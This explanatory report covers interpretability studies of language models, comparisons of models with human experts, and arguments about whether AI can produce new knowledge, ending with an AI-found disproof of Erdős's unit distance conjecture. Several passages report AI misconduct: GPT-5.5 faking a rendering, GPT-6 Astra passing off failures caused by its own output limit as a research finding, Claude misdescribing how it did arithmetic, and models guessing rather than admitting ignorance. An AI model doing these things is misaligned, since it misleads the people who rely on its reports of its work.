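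This first probe had to be fairly complex. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that a much simpler probe reached 99.6% accuracy if it classified pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. The network represents the board from the point of view of whoever moves next.

However, the model doesn't always seem to need the whole board. Late in the game, the same researchers could often read the correct legal moves from an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable. Most squares are full by then, so a simpler rule may be enough.

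Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked for such shortcuts in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by fine-tuning Othello networks on new tasks. When they fine-tuned one to draw the board, it often gave some discs the wrong colour, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. They concluded that the network recovers "enough of" the board to find legal moves.

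Even so, what the networks had learned was useful for other tasks. A transformer first trained to predict moves was 95.6% accurate after fine-tuning to judge which player had more discs, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch. Together, the Othello studies are strong evidence that the networks represent the board internally, but they may combine this representation with shortcuts that work only for predicting moves.

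### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Vafa and colleagues' best-known experiment concerns planets. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law that also applies to many other things. It gives the gravitational force between two masses, m₁ and m₂, at a distance r as

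F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where G is a constant. The researchers asked whether a network that learned to predict orbits would also discover something like this law.

Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million sequences of positions from simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' positions almost perfectly, even in new systems. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, giving it the correct force at 1% of the points along the orbits in our own solar system. It predicted the force poorly at the remaining points.

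Next, they fine-tuned the network on forces from thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, and none resembled Newton's. In one, the force depended only on the mass of one body, not on distance. When they based the predictions on the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time. They concluded that the network had learned separate rules of thumb instead of one law.

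*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. At the start of training, the network treated neighbouring intervals as no more related than distant ones, and it never learned an accurate map of their positions. Without reliable distances, it could hardly have learned a law that depends on distance.

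Liu and colleagues gave their own networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up. They varied how many past positions a network could use. With 100 positions, a probe could recover the size and shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly, but it was less accurate for the force. With only two, it recovered the force almost perfectly but was less accurate for the ellipse. Two positions are enough for Newton's method because they show both where the planet is and how fast it is moving.

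The networks given long histories had learned something close to Kepler's solution, and they predicted orbits better than those given two positions. Training for accurate predictions therefore didn't favor the deeper law. The reply weakens Vafa and colleagues' experiment as evidence that transformers can't learn physical laws, but it strengthens their broader point that excellent predictions don't show which regularity a network has learned. Because the reply relies on probes, it shows that the force could be decoded from the activations, but not that the network used it.

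Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three language models of the time, including OpenAI's o3. They gave each model a planet's positions and ten values of the force, without saying what the values measured, and asked for the rest. Most of the answers were poor. Newton's law was certainly in the models' training data, so the difficulty was probably recognising that it applied.

### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

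Language models learn arithmetic alongside everything else, and may never develop a procedure as neat as rotation. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined four base models with 6 to 70 billion parameters, mainly the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The models had to answer problems such as 226 − 68 without writing any steps.

To find the components that mattered, the researchers copied in activity from a different problem, such as 21 + 17, one component at a time, and measured how far the answer shifted. They then examined individual neurons, which each produce a single number within a layer. In the layers that produce the answer, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to explain most of the model's performance on each type of calculation.

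Many of these neurons responded to simple patterns. One was active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it made all the numbers in that range more likely. Others responded to features such as whether the first number was even. No single neuron identifies the answer, but their effects add up. Suppose one neuron makes results from 150 to 180 more likely, another does the same for results from 130 to 160, and a third for results ending in 8. Only 158, the correct answer, is made more likely by all three.

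Switching off the neurons for one kind of pattern lowered accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell less. The researchers call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics" and place it between memorisation and a true algorithm. It lets the model answer problems it has never seen, but the model sometimes fails because the heuristics don't give the correct answer enough support.

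The researchers followed the mechanism through training in one model, Pythia. The rules of thumb already produced most of its correct answers at the earliest stage they examined, and no general procedure later replaced them. But these models read a number such as 226 as a single token, which makes it hard to work digit by digit as people do on paper. A model that reads digits separately, or one that can write down its working, might learn a different method.

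### Inside a commercial model

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. The researchers built a more readable approximation of the model from 30 million features, many of which respond to a single recognisable idea, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. They traced how the features affected one another on a particular prompt, then tested the resulting explanation by intervening in the original model.

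For 36 + 59, the researchers found two parallel pathways in Claude. One estimated that the answer was near 92. The other used the memorised fact that adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is correct. When they asked Claude how it got the answer, it described carrying the 1, as children learn at school. Its explanation came from what people write about addition rather than from the method it had used.

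These pathways look much like Nikankin and colleagues' rules of thumb, but one of them, a memorised rule for adding the single digits 6 and 9, is also used in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. The feature for 6 plus 9 was active when Claude was about to write the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Journals usually publish one volume a year, so the year is the volume number plus the year before the journal began, in this case 36 + 1959 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, Claude predicted 1998.

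Claude could also take an intermediate step without writing it down. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it activated features for Texas and then for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, it answered "Sacramento". A more direct link from Dallas to Austin was also active, so a procedure and a shortcut both contributed to the answer.

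Claude produces one token at a time, but the study found that it can select a rhyming word in advance and choose some of the tokens before it to reach that word. When Claude had to rhyme with a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before it wrote the first word of the next line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a line that led towards "habit" instead. In 25 other poems, they inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word, and the line ended with that word 70% of the time.

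However, the researchers found such plans in only about half of the poems they examined. They also say their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose to present the successes. The examples show that these mechanisms exist, but not how much of Claude's behaviour they explain.

### Tracing answers back to training documents

Looking inside a model doesn't show which documents it learned from. In principle, we could measure a document's influence by training the model again without it, but this would be far too expensive to repeat for millions of documents. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used an approximation called an influence function:

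influence of document x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ is the model's parameters, L is the loss on the document and f is the log-probability of the model's answer. ∇ gives the direction of parameter change that raises L or f fastest. H describes how sharply the loss on the rest of the training data rises when the parameters change. A document has a large positive influence if learning from it moves the parameters in a direction that makes the answer more likely.

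The researchers studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on the answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions per model. They then searched the 500 most influential documents for each answer:

| | Answer found, 7-billion model | Answer found, 35-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 55% | 30% |
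| Mathematical questions | 7.4% | 0% |

For the mathematical questions, the influential documents more often showed a method. In 20 questions, the models had to find the slope of the line through two points, which is (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁). Documents with this formula or code for it were among the top 100 for 16 of these questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, although the numbers were different.

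This contrast is partly expected, because a document is much more likely to mention the height of Everest than the result of (7 − 4) × 7. But for 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found documents containing the answer to at least one step, and these documents were not among the most influential.

A more serious limitation is that the 5 million documents were a small sample of the training data, so the models might have relied on rare documents outside the sample that contained the answers. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely for such simple mathematics, and their view is supported by the consistent influence of documents that show the method. They do not claim that models never retrieve solutions, and the result may not extend to harder problems.

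### How much text do models copy?

Studies of copying find that models both store answers and learn procedures, since they write mostly new text but sometimes repeat long passages. In *How Much Do Language Models Copy From Their Training Data?* (2021), McCoy and colleagues compared text from GPT-2 and three smaller models with human writing. The models' combinations of individual words were less original than people's, but their overall sentence structures were at least as original. The models sometimes repeated passages of more than 1,000 words from their training data.

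*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2022) measured how much training text models can repeat when given the start of a passage. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, could continue at least 1% of its training text word for word. Larger models memorised more, and they were most likely to memorise passages that appeared many times in the data.

Models also copy text when given ordinary requests. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024), Aerni and colleagues found that, for some kinds of request, up to 15% of the text from popular chatbots matched snippets from the internet. People given the same tasks produced far less matching text. But many of these snippets are stock phrases, which a model can use while solving a new problem. A model can also restate someone else's solution in new words, which a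 search for exact matches would miss.

### Which kinds of pattern matching remain?

Retrieving stored text can't explain the Othello network's correct predictions for impossible boards, or the addition network's correct answers for new pairs of numbers. Retrieval is still a good explanation for verbatim copying, and probably for many factual answers. Surface word statistics can't explain why changing one internal feature makes Claude answer Sacramento instead of Austin, or why it chooses a rhyme before writing the line.

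Substitution can't explain the addition network, though it is harder to rule out. Replacing one number in a sum with another always changes the answer, so no two numbers are interchangeable, and every new pair lies outside the coverage of the training data as Chang and colleagues define it. Substitution is harder to rule out because a neuron that treats 26, 36 and 46 alike for ending in 6 groups numbers that behaved alike in training, which is close to what Chang and colleagues mean by pattern matching.

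The models in these studies are all smaller or older than the leading systems of late 2026, so the balance between shortcuts and procedures may have changed. Two of the studies suggest that larger models rely more on general representations. Ruis and colleagues found that the larger Command R model depended even less on individual documents when reasoning than the smaller one did. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more of its features across languages than a smaller model did.

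Rotations, ellipses and rules about last digits count as pattern matching in the broadest sense, but they differ in how widely they apply. The rotation gives the right answer for every pair of numbers. An ellipse describes only an undisturbed orbit, so it would give the wrong position for a spacecraft that fires its engine.

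## How do models compare with experts in professional work?

To measure how well models do expert work, researchers give them tasks from professional work and compare the results with those of people in the field. Knowing how a model works inside isn't enough to judge its results, because it could do expert work with rough rules of thumb or fall short with exact procedures. The comparison depends on whom the researchers choose. Some use one ordinary working professional, while in forecasting the usual standard is the combined judgment of a group with outstanding records.

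### Research calculations in physics

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, asked specialists in theoretical physics for unpublished problems from current research, with answers that are easy to check but hard to guess, and received 50, on subjects from fluid flow to black holes. Specialists often adapted a problem from one of their recent papers. For example, one paper contained a calculation for black holes in a five-dimensional spacetime, and the new problem required a similar calculation in four dimensions. A solver had to find the paper, adapt its equations and write a program to solve them. This took one of that earlier paper's authors about a day, and the researchers estimate that other experts would have needed several days before AI tools existed.

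Five AI agents, which are models equipped with software for carrying out tasks such as running programs, attempted every problem once without human help:

| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

With only one attempt per problem, gaps of a few problems may be luck. Astra's 50 attempts with web search cost $116, or about $2.33 each.

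The researchers had at first marked several more of Astra's answers as wrong. When consulted, the specialists found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answers matched the corrected versions. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) also found faulty grading when experts re-marked other physics tests, on which the leading models scored close to the maximum.

With web search, Astra failed only one problem, which gave a curve and asked for an equation that would produce it. No other agent solved it either. Some of the weaker agents' mistakes looked like the errors on altered riddles. For example, Gemini and GLM applied the five-dimensional formulas to the four-dimensional problem, which called for different ones.

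Turning off web search made little difference on average, even though many problems depend on formulas from specialist papers. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised much of the physics literature. But the models can't have memorised the final answers, because as far as the researchers know, nobody had published them. They had to adapt known methods to new conditions.

No physicist sat the test, so Astra is compared with the specialists' own solutions and the researchers' estimates of how long those solutions take. By that standard, Astra calculates about as well as leading specialists do in their own subjects, and it covers far more subjects than any of them. But Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems, because someone has already chosen the question and the methods exist. They also report, from experience rather than measurement, that agents lack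 physicists' taste in problems and are poor at switching to a simpler but equally interesting problem when one proves too hard.

A model can also reach the correct number through an incomplete argument. *PHYRD* (2026) gives models 63 published results to derive and 43 problems in which the theoretical conditions have changed. The remaining failures involved missing arguments and theoretical structure as well as algebra.

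### Diagnosing patients from written cases

The best-known comparisons with physicians date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models have since overtaken the ones tested. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises in which the solver reads a short description of the patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A separate program supplies the findings. A system built on OpenAI's o3 made the right diagnosis in 80% of cases, or 85.5% in a more expensive configuration. The 21 American and British physicians who tried some of the cases averaged 20%.

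The gap is large, but the conditions of the comparison favoured the system. The journal had published the cases partly because they were hard, and a hospital would normally send such patients to a specialist, but the physicians were generalists. They also could not consult colleagues or look anything up.

*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (2024), by Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, tested OpenAI's o1 on ordinary records from a Boston emergency department. Using the information available when patients first arrived, o1 gave the correct diagnosis or one very close to it in about two thirds of cases. Two experienced physicians who read the same records each did so in about half. Two physicians are a small sample, but they were fully qualified for this work, and the cases were not chosen for being puzzling.

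Doctors who can use a model may still be less accurate than the model alone. In a 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning, and those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access.

All three studies start from information that somebody has already written down. A doctor who examines a patient has to decide what to ask and what to record, and may notice signs that nobody writes down, as the neonatal nurses did. The results are strong evidence about how models compare with physicians at interpreting a case, but much weaker evidence about the rest of a physician's work.

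### Forecasting against the best forecasters

Forecasting has a stricter human standard. Researchers usually compare a model with the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. A reader responding to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* pointed out that the median usually beats any one member of such a group, so a model could be better than most superforecasters and still score worse than the median.

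Researchers score the forecasts with the Brier score. For N questions, it is

(1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the predicted probability and oᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

*ForecastBench* (2024) compared expert forecasters with models on 200 questions about future events, and the experts clearly outperformed the models. Earlier in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the superforecasters' lead at 0.017 points, about one year of progress at the models' recent pace. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the difference between superforecasters and several AI systems was no longer statistically significant.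 The top AI system, from Cassi AI, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to combine them.

The institute has not collected new forecasts from superforecasters since 2024. It estimates how they would have done on later questions, and acknowledges that the estimate becomes less reliable with time. *Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, the firm that employs many superforecasters, objects that the AI systems are being compared with people who stopped taking part two years ago.

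Another problem is that, on questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on events, forecasters are given the current market price, which already combines many people's judgments. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August had done worse than that price. After allowing for the number of forecasters tested, neither Cassi's system nor the superforecasters clearly beat it. A program that simply copied the price would have ranked near the top, so success on these questions is poor evidence of independent skill.

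Metaculus, a forecasting website, compared ten professional forecasters with the leading bots. Its *FutureEval Spring Results* covers questions about January to May 2026, such as whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. The professionals answered 99 of the questions and narrowly beat the bots. The newest models came out after this tournament, so it doesn't show who would win now.

Tests on past events avoid the wait for results, but a system that uses search may find the outcomes. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that its developers said could match expert forecasters. On two sets of questions with known outcomes, it scored 0.108 against the superforecasters' 0.111. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, some of the system's search results may have revealed what happened.

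The evidence therefore suggests that specially built systems nearly match a group of the best human forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes that ordinary commercial models were still well behind professionals in Metaculus's results for May.

### Tasks from 44 occupations

Most professional work has no single right answer, so people have to judge it. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's researchers collected tasks from 44 occupations in nine sectors of the American economy. The tasks, such as writing legal briefs, making slide decks and forecasting sales, took professionals an average of seven hours. Experts compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which, and chose the better one or called it a tie, as Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* explains.

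When the GDPval benchmark launched in September 2025, experts rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professional's on 47.6% of 220 tasks (Axios, *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work*, 2025). By December, GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9% (Arora, *GDPVAL*, 2025). Newer models probably score higher.

Models are compared with a single piece of work by a competent professional. Two equally good professionals would each win half of the time if there were no ties, so 70.9% is a good result against a typical expert. It is little evidence of how models compare with the best person in each occupation. The measure also doesn't record how bad the losing work was in the other 29.1% of cases. An employer could tolerate a slightly worse slide deck, but not a legal brief that cites the wrong law.

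Freelance projects have proved much harder. The Remote Labor Index uses real jobs in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human judges decide whether a client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to a paid professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index came out in 2025. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

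The agents had generous conditions. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, they could use more than 30 professional programs for up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent criticised their drafts. GPT-5.5 faked one rendering, which the judges could detect only by inspecting the 3D model's geometry. Scale AI analysed the 2025 agents' failed submissions and found that 45.6% were not of professional quality and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed, with missing source files or videos that stopped early, for example.

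Fable 5 is newer than GPT-5.2, so the lower score doesn't come from testing weaker models. The projects differ from GDPval's tasks in length, amount of visual work and judging requirements.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested whether AI models could replace its own staff. In the first round, in October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and experiment design. Each model had its own workspace and about as much context as a new employee would get, but only one attempt and no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

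In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch staff graded models' work against a list of what they would expect from a colleague. The best performers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of these requirements on average. Epoch would still have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It limited their output so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do, rather than as a result of its own limit. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics but still produced a chart too cluttered to read easily.

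A second round in November tested newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are almost equal on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. But on one task, analysing a data centre, two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor.

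A model can score zero on whole tasks and still have considerable skill, because the chances of missing each requirement compound, as errors do over the moves of a long Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Epoch also dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably, so the test excludes work that the group has already begun to automate. The test also measures models against one organisation's standards, and those elsewhere may be higher or just different. But people at Epoch routinely meet all of the requirements, and they would have to check and repair the models' work before using it.

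### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

A professional who doesn't know something can say so. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the model-testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures whether models do the same. Its hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly instead of declining to answer, out of all those it fails to answer correctly.

In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor. In the firm's October and November tests, the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

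Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. If the first has a rate of 59%, it answers about 24 of the other 40 incorrectly, so 28% of the answers it gives are wrong. If the second has a rate of 4%, it answers about two incorrectly, so 3% of its answers are wrong. A user can rely on the second model's answers far more, even though both models get the same number right.

Training may explain part of the difference. If reinforcement learning gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, a wrong answer scores the same as declining to answer, so guessing can only help. If a wrong answer lost a point and declining still scored 0, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model had more than a 50% chance of being right. A developer can therefore change how often a model guesses by changing the scoring, without adding to its knowledge.

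In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick (2026) considers Claude Fable 5.2 close to matching most experts at most intellectual work on a computer. He says its remaining weaknesses are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". That may be true of his own projects, but several of the strongest models still guess on about half of the obscure questions they can't answer.

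### What separates the strong fields from the weak ones?

Models match the best specialists at some work but don't meet an ordinary employer's standards at other work. Any explanation has to account for both, and also for how models perform outside the professions, as in *Slay the Spire*, a deck-building strategy video game. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra wins 98% of games at the basic difficulty, but at the hardest level the best model wins 20%, while top human players win about 85%.

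| Task | Human standard | Leading models' result | Can a computer score it? | Does the request specify the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics calculations | Leading specialists' solutions | About equal | Yes | Yes |
| Diagnosis from records | Individual physicians | Better | Mostly | Yes |
| Forecasting | Median of a group of the best | Close to equal | Yes, later | Yes |
| *Slay the Spire*, hardest level | Top players | Much worse | Yes | Yes |
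| GDPval tasks | One working professional | Often as good or better | No | Mostly |
| Freelance projects | One paid professional | Usually worse | No | Partly |
| Epoch's tasks | The group's own employees | Not good enough | No | Partly |

**Checkable answers** help because developers can use them as rewards. This fits the physics results, but the game also has a clear winner, and models still lose at its hardest level. A reliable score makes training possible, but developers still have to train on that kind of task. Models also did well on GDPval, even though only people could judge the work.

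More of the results fit the explanation that models do better when the request is precise. Epoch's researchers found that models did better at coding and data analysis than at designing or interpreting experiments, and Chandra and colleagues similarly distinguish calculating an answer from choosing the question. But this doesn't explain the results for the game, whose rules are also precise. Like many freelance projects, the game involves long work with images, in which one mistake can ruin the result. Kelly and colleagues found that misread images caused most errors on easy questions, which suggests that vision is a separate weakness.

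Having many written examples should also help, and the physics models benefited from the literature they had memorised. But they can't have needed many examples of every problem, because few people write about some of these specialised subjects. Models are also not good at the hardest level of *Slay the Spire*, even though people have written about the game for almost a decade. Having a written method seems to matter more than the number of examples, provided the model can carry it out.

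Feedback was one of Kahneman and Klein's two conditions for skilled intuition. Human forecasters seem to lack it, because they may wait months to learn whether a prediction was right. A developer can test a system on thousands of past questions and average several models' forecasts to cancel out scattered errors, which gives machines an advantage that people can't easily copy. In Epoch's test, the employees had the advantage in feedback, since they had learned from colleagues' comments on earlier work and the models got no comments.

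Employees often gain tacit knowledge that way, which nobody writes down. In *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, Schaal (2025) scored 19,000 job tasks on tacit knowledge, data availability and two other factors. He estimates that management, science and engineering are the most exposed to automation, and maintenance, farming and construction the least. These predictions are based on task descriptions, and Epoch's results show how much a single job can vary. For example, a researcher may hand over the data analysis but still have to decide which result matters.

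Unwritten standards would explain why Epoch's examples of good charts were not enough, and why models preferred their own work to better human work. A model that can't tell which draft is better gains little from writing a second one. Epoch has put part of its standard into words in a list of requirements. Giving models that list would test whether they had failed because they didn't know what Epoch wanted, in which case they should do much better, or because they lacked the skill to produce it.

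## Can a system trained on the past produce new knowledge?

Professionals already know how to do most of the tasks in these comparisons. Research requires new results, and several writers have argued that a system trained on existing text can't produce them. Two detailed versions of this argument appeared in 2024 and 2025, shortly before AI systems began to settle famous open problems in mathematics.

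### Why prediction might rule out discovery

Felin and Holweg, in *Theory Is All You Need*, accept that a language model can write sentences nobody has written before, but deny that it can arrive at a belief that contradicts its training data. They imagine a model trained in 1633 on everything written up to then. Most astronomers had put the Earth at the centre of the universe, so the model would conclude that Galileo was wrong. It would be more likely to endorse astrology, which the respected astronomer Tycho Brahe had defended in print.

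Their longer example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte observed that no flying bird weighs more than 50 pounds and concluded that people would never fly. The physicist Lord Kelvin also thought that heavier-than-air flying machines were impossible. In 1903 Samuel Langley's attempts failed in front of large audiences, and the New York Times estimated that success would take one million to ten million years. The Wright brothers flew nine weeks after Langley's failure.

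Felin and Holweg call this kind of gap between belief and evidence a data-belief asymmetry. The Wrights believed in flight, so they divided it into problems of lift, propulsion and steering, and used these problems to decide which experiments to run. The experiments produced data that nobody had before. On this view, a system whose beliefs follow the existing data would have no reason to begin such experiments.

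But people can test an idea without believing it. Someone who gave the Wrights a 2% chance should have bet against them at even odds, but should also have paid for their experiments if a working aeroplane was worth more than 50 times the cost. Felin and Holweg admit that they chose a case in which the unpopular belief turned out to be right. Many unpopular beliefs are wrong, and it takes experiments to tell which. They also allow, in a footnote, that future AI systems might reproduce the kind of reasoning they describe.

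Their model of 1633 could also have learned from observations, not just opinions. In 1631 Pierre Gassendi watched Mercury cross the face of the Sun, as Johannes Kepler had predicted using Sun-centred tables. Training a model to predict such observations would have tended to favour Kepler's tables over older ones. It is doubtful that the model would also have inferred that the Earth moves, since Vafa and colleagues' network predicted orbits accurately without finding Newton's law.

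In *The Einstein AI model* (2025), Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, recalls being an excellent student who could predict what examiners would ask. He became a mediocre researcher during his doctorate because he found it hard to question what he had learned. He expects the same weakness in models, which developers test on questions with known answers. Wolf writes that Copernicus made his discovery "despite all his training dataset", and he thinks the hard part was asking the question. Fortune (2025) reports his related argument that in discovery, as in art, people want the most interesting possibility rather than the most likely one.

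The point about likelihood is much weaker now, because context, search and reinforcement learning can all lead a system to an answer that was rare in its training data. The point about questions is harder to answer. Wolf expected models to find a proof more elegant than those of the best mathematicians, but said in advance that this would not count. He took the same view of AlphaGo's move 37, and thought that inventing a game like Go would be the equivalent of Einstein's achievement.

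### Three kinds of creativity

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, in her 1990 book *The Creative Mind*, distinguished three kinds of creativity. The first combines familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as an analogy does. The second explores what accepted rules allow and finds something nobody had noticed, such as a new chess opening. The third transforms the rules themselves, as mathematicians did in the 19th century when they dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and developed new geometries.

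Felin and Holweg think models can only repackage existing knowledge, so their argument would rule out useful examples of all three, apart from lucky accidents. Wolf is mainly concerned with transforming, but he also made a claim about combining when he wrote in 2025 that models had not produced any new knowledge by connecting previously unrelated facts.

Boden also separated ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes a case where the difference mattered. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price used AI to work on problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. On Christmas morning in 2025, Barreto announced what they thought was the first solution by a language model working alone. Within hours, someone pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem himself in 1977.

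### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a line can give 8 such pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives 12. For large n, Erdős found an arrangement with about

n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. The second term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and he conjectured that every arrangement has this limitation. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had proved him wrong. For infinitely many values of n, the model's method gives at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number greater than zero.

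*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), by nine mathematicians, explains and simplifies the proof. The proof starts from Erdős's own method of choosing a distance that occurs in many directions. On a grid with whole-number coordinates, two points are √65 apart if they differ by 1 along one axis and 8 along the other, or by 4 and 7. Counting every order and sign, a point far from the edge has 16 partners at this distance. Shrinking the grid until √65 becomes 1 turns these into unit distances.

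| Squared distance | Prime factors | Partners of each point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 8 |
| 65 | 5 × 13 | 16 |
| 1,105 | 5 × 13 × 17 | 32 |
| 32,045 | 5 × 13 × 17 × 29 | 64 |

Each extra prime doubles the number of partners, but the number of points has to grow in proportion to the squared distance. Only primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 work, and each new one is larger than the last. The next is 37, so reaching 128 partners takes about 37 times as many points.

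The doubling occurs because these primes can be factored in a larger number system, the Gaussian integers. These are numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1, and each one corresponds to a point on the grid. For example, 5 is not prime in this system because it equals (2 + i)(2 − i). Every suitable prime splits into two factors this way, and choosing the other factor gives a different direction.

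OpenAI's model replaced the Gaussian integers with larger number systems that also contain roots of other equations. A Gaussian integer has two coordinates. In a system with 2f coordinates, a single ordinary prime can split into f pairs of factors, giving f choices instead of one. Erdős used more and more primes in a fixed number system, while the new proof uses fixed primes in larger and larger systems.

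In the mathematicians' version, a system of this size provides at least

((k + 1)/r²)^f

directions. Here k is the number of times the construction may use each factor, and r limits how thinly the system's numbers are spread. If r stays the same while f grows, a large enough k makes the number of directions grow exponentially. A theorem that Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich proved in the 1960s guarantees that suitable systems exist. The construction then takes all the points within a fixed size and flattens them onto a plane in a way that keeps the chosen distances equal to 1.

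To see why this beats the grid, suppose an arrangement has n = A^f points and each point has c^f partners, where A and c are fixed and c is greater than 1. Each point then has n^δ partners, with δ = log c / log A. If A were 1,000 and c were 2, δ would be about 0.1. The simplified proof gives a far smaller δ, about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Will Sawin, one of the nine, has since raised it to 0.014. Even so, n^0.014 reaches 2 only when n is about 3 × 10²¹.

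### Was the idea a recombination?

Nearly every ingredient of the proof had a precedent. Erdős's grid is the simplest case of the new construction. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar counting argument about primes that split. Other mathematicians had built ever-larger number systems with more splitting than the proof needs, and had applied such systems to error-correcting codes and sphere packing. The new step was to let the number system grow without limit in this problem about the plane.

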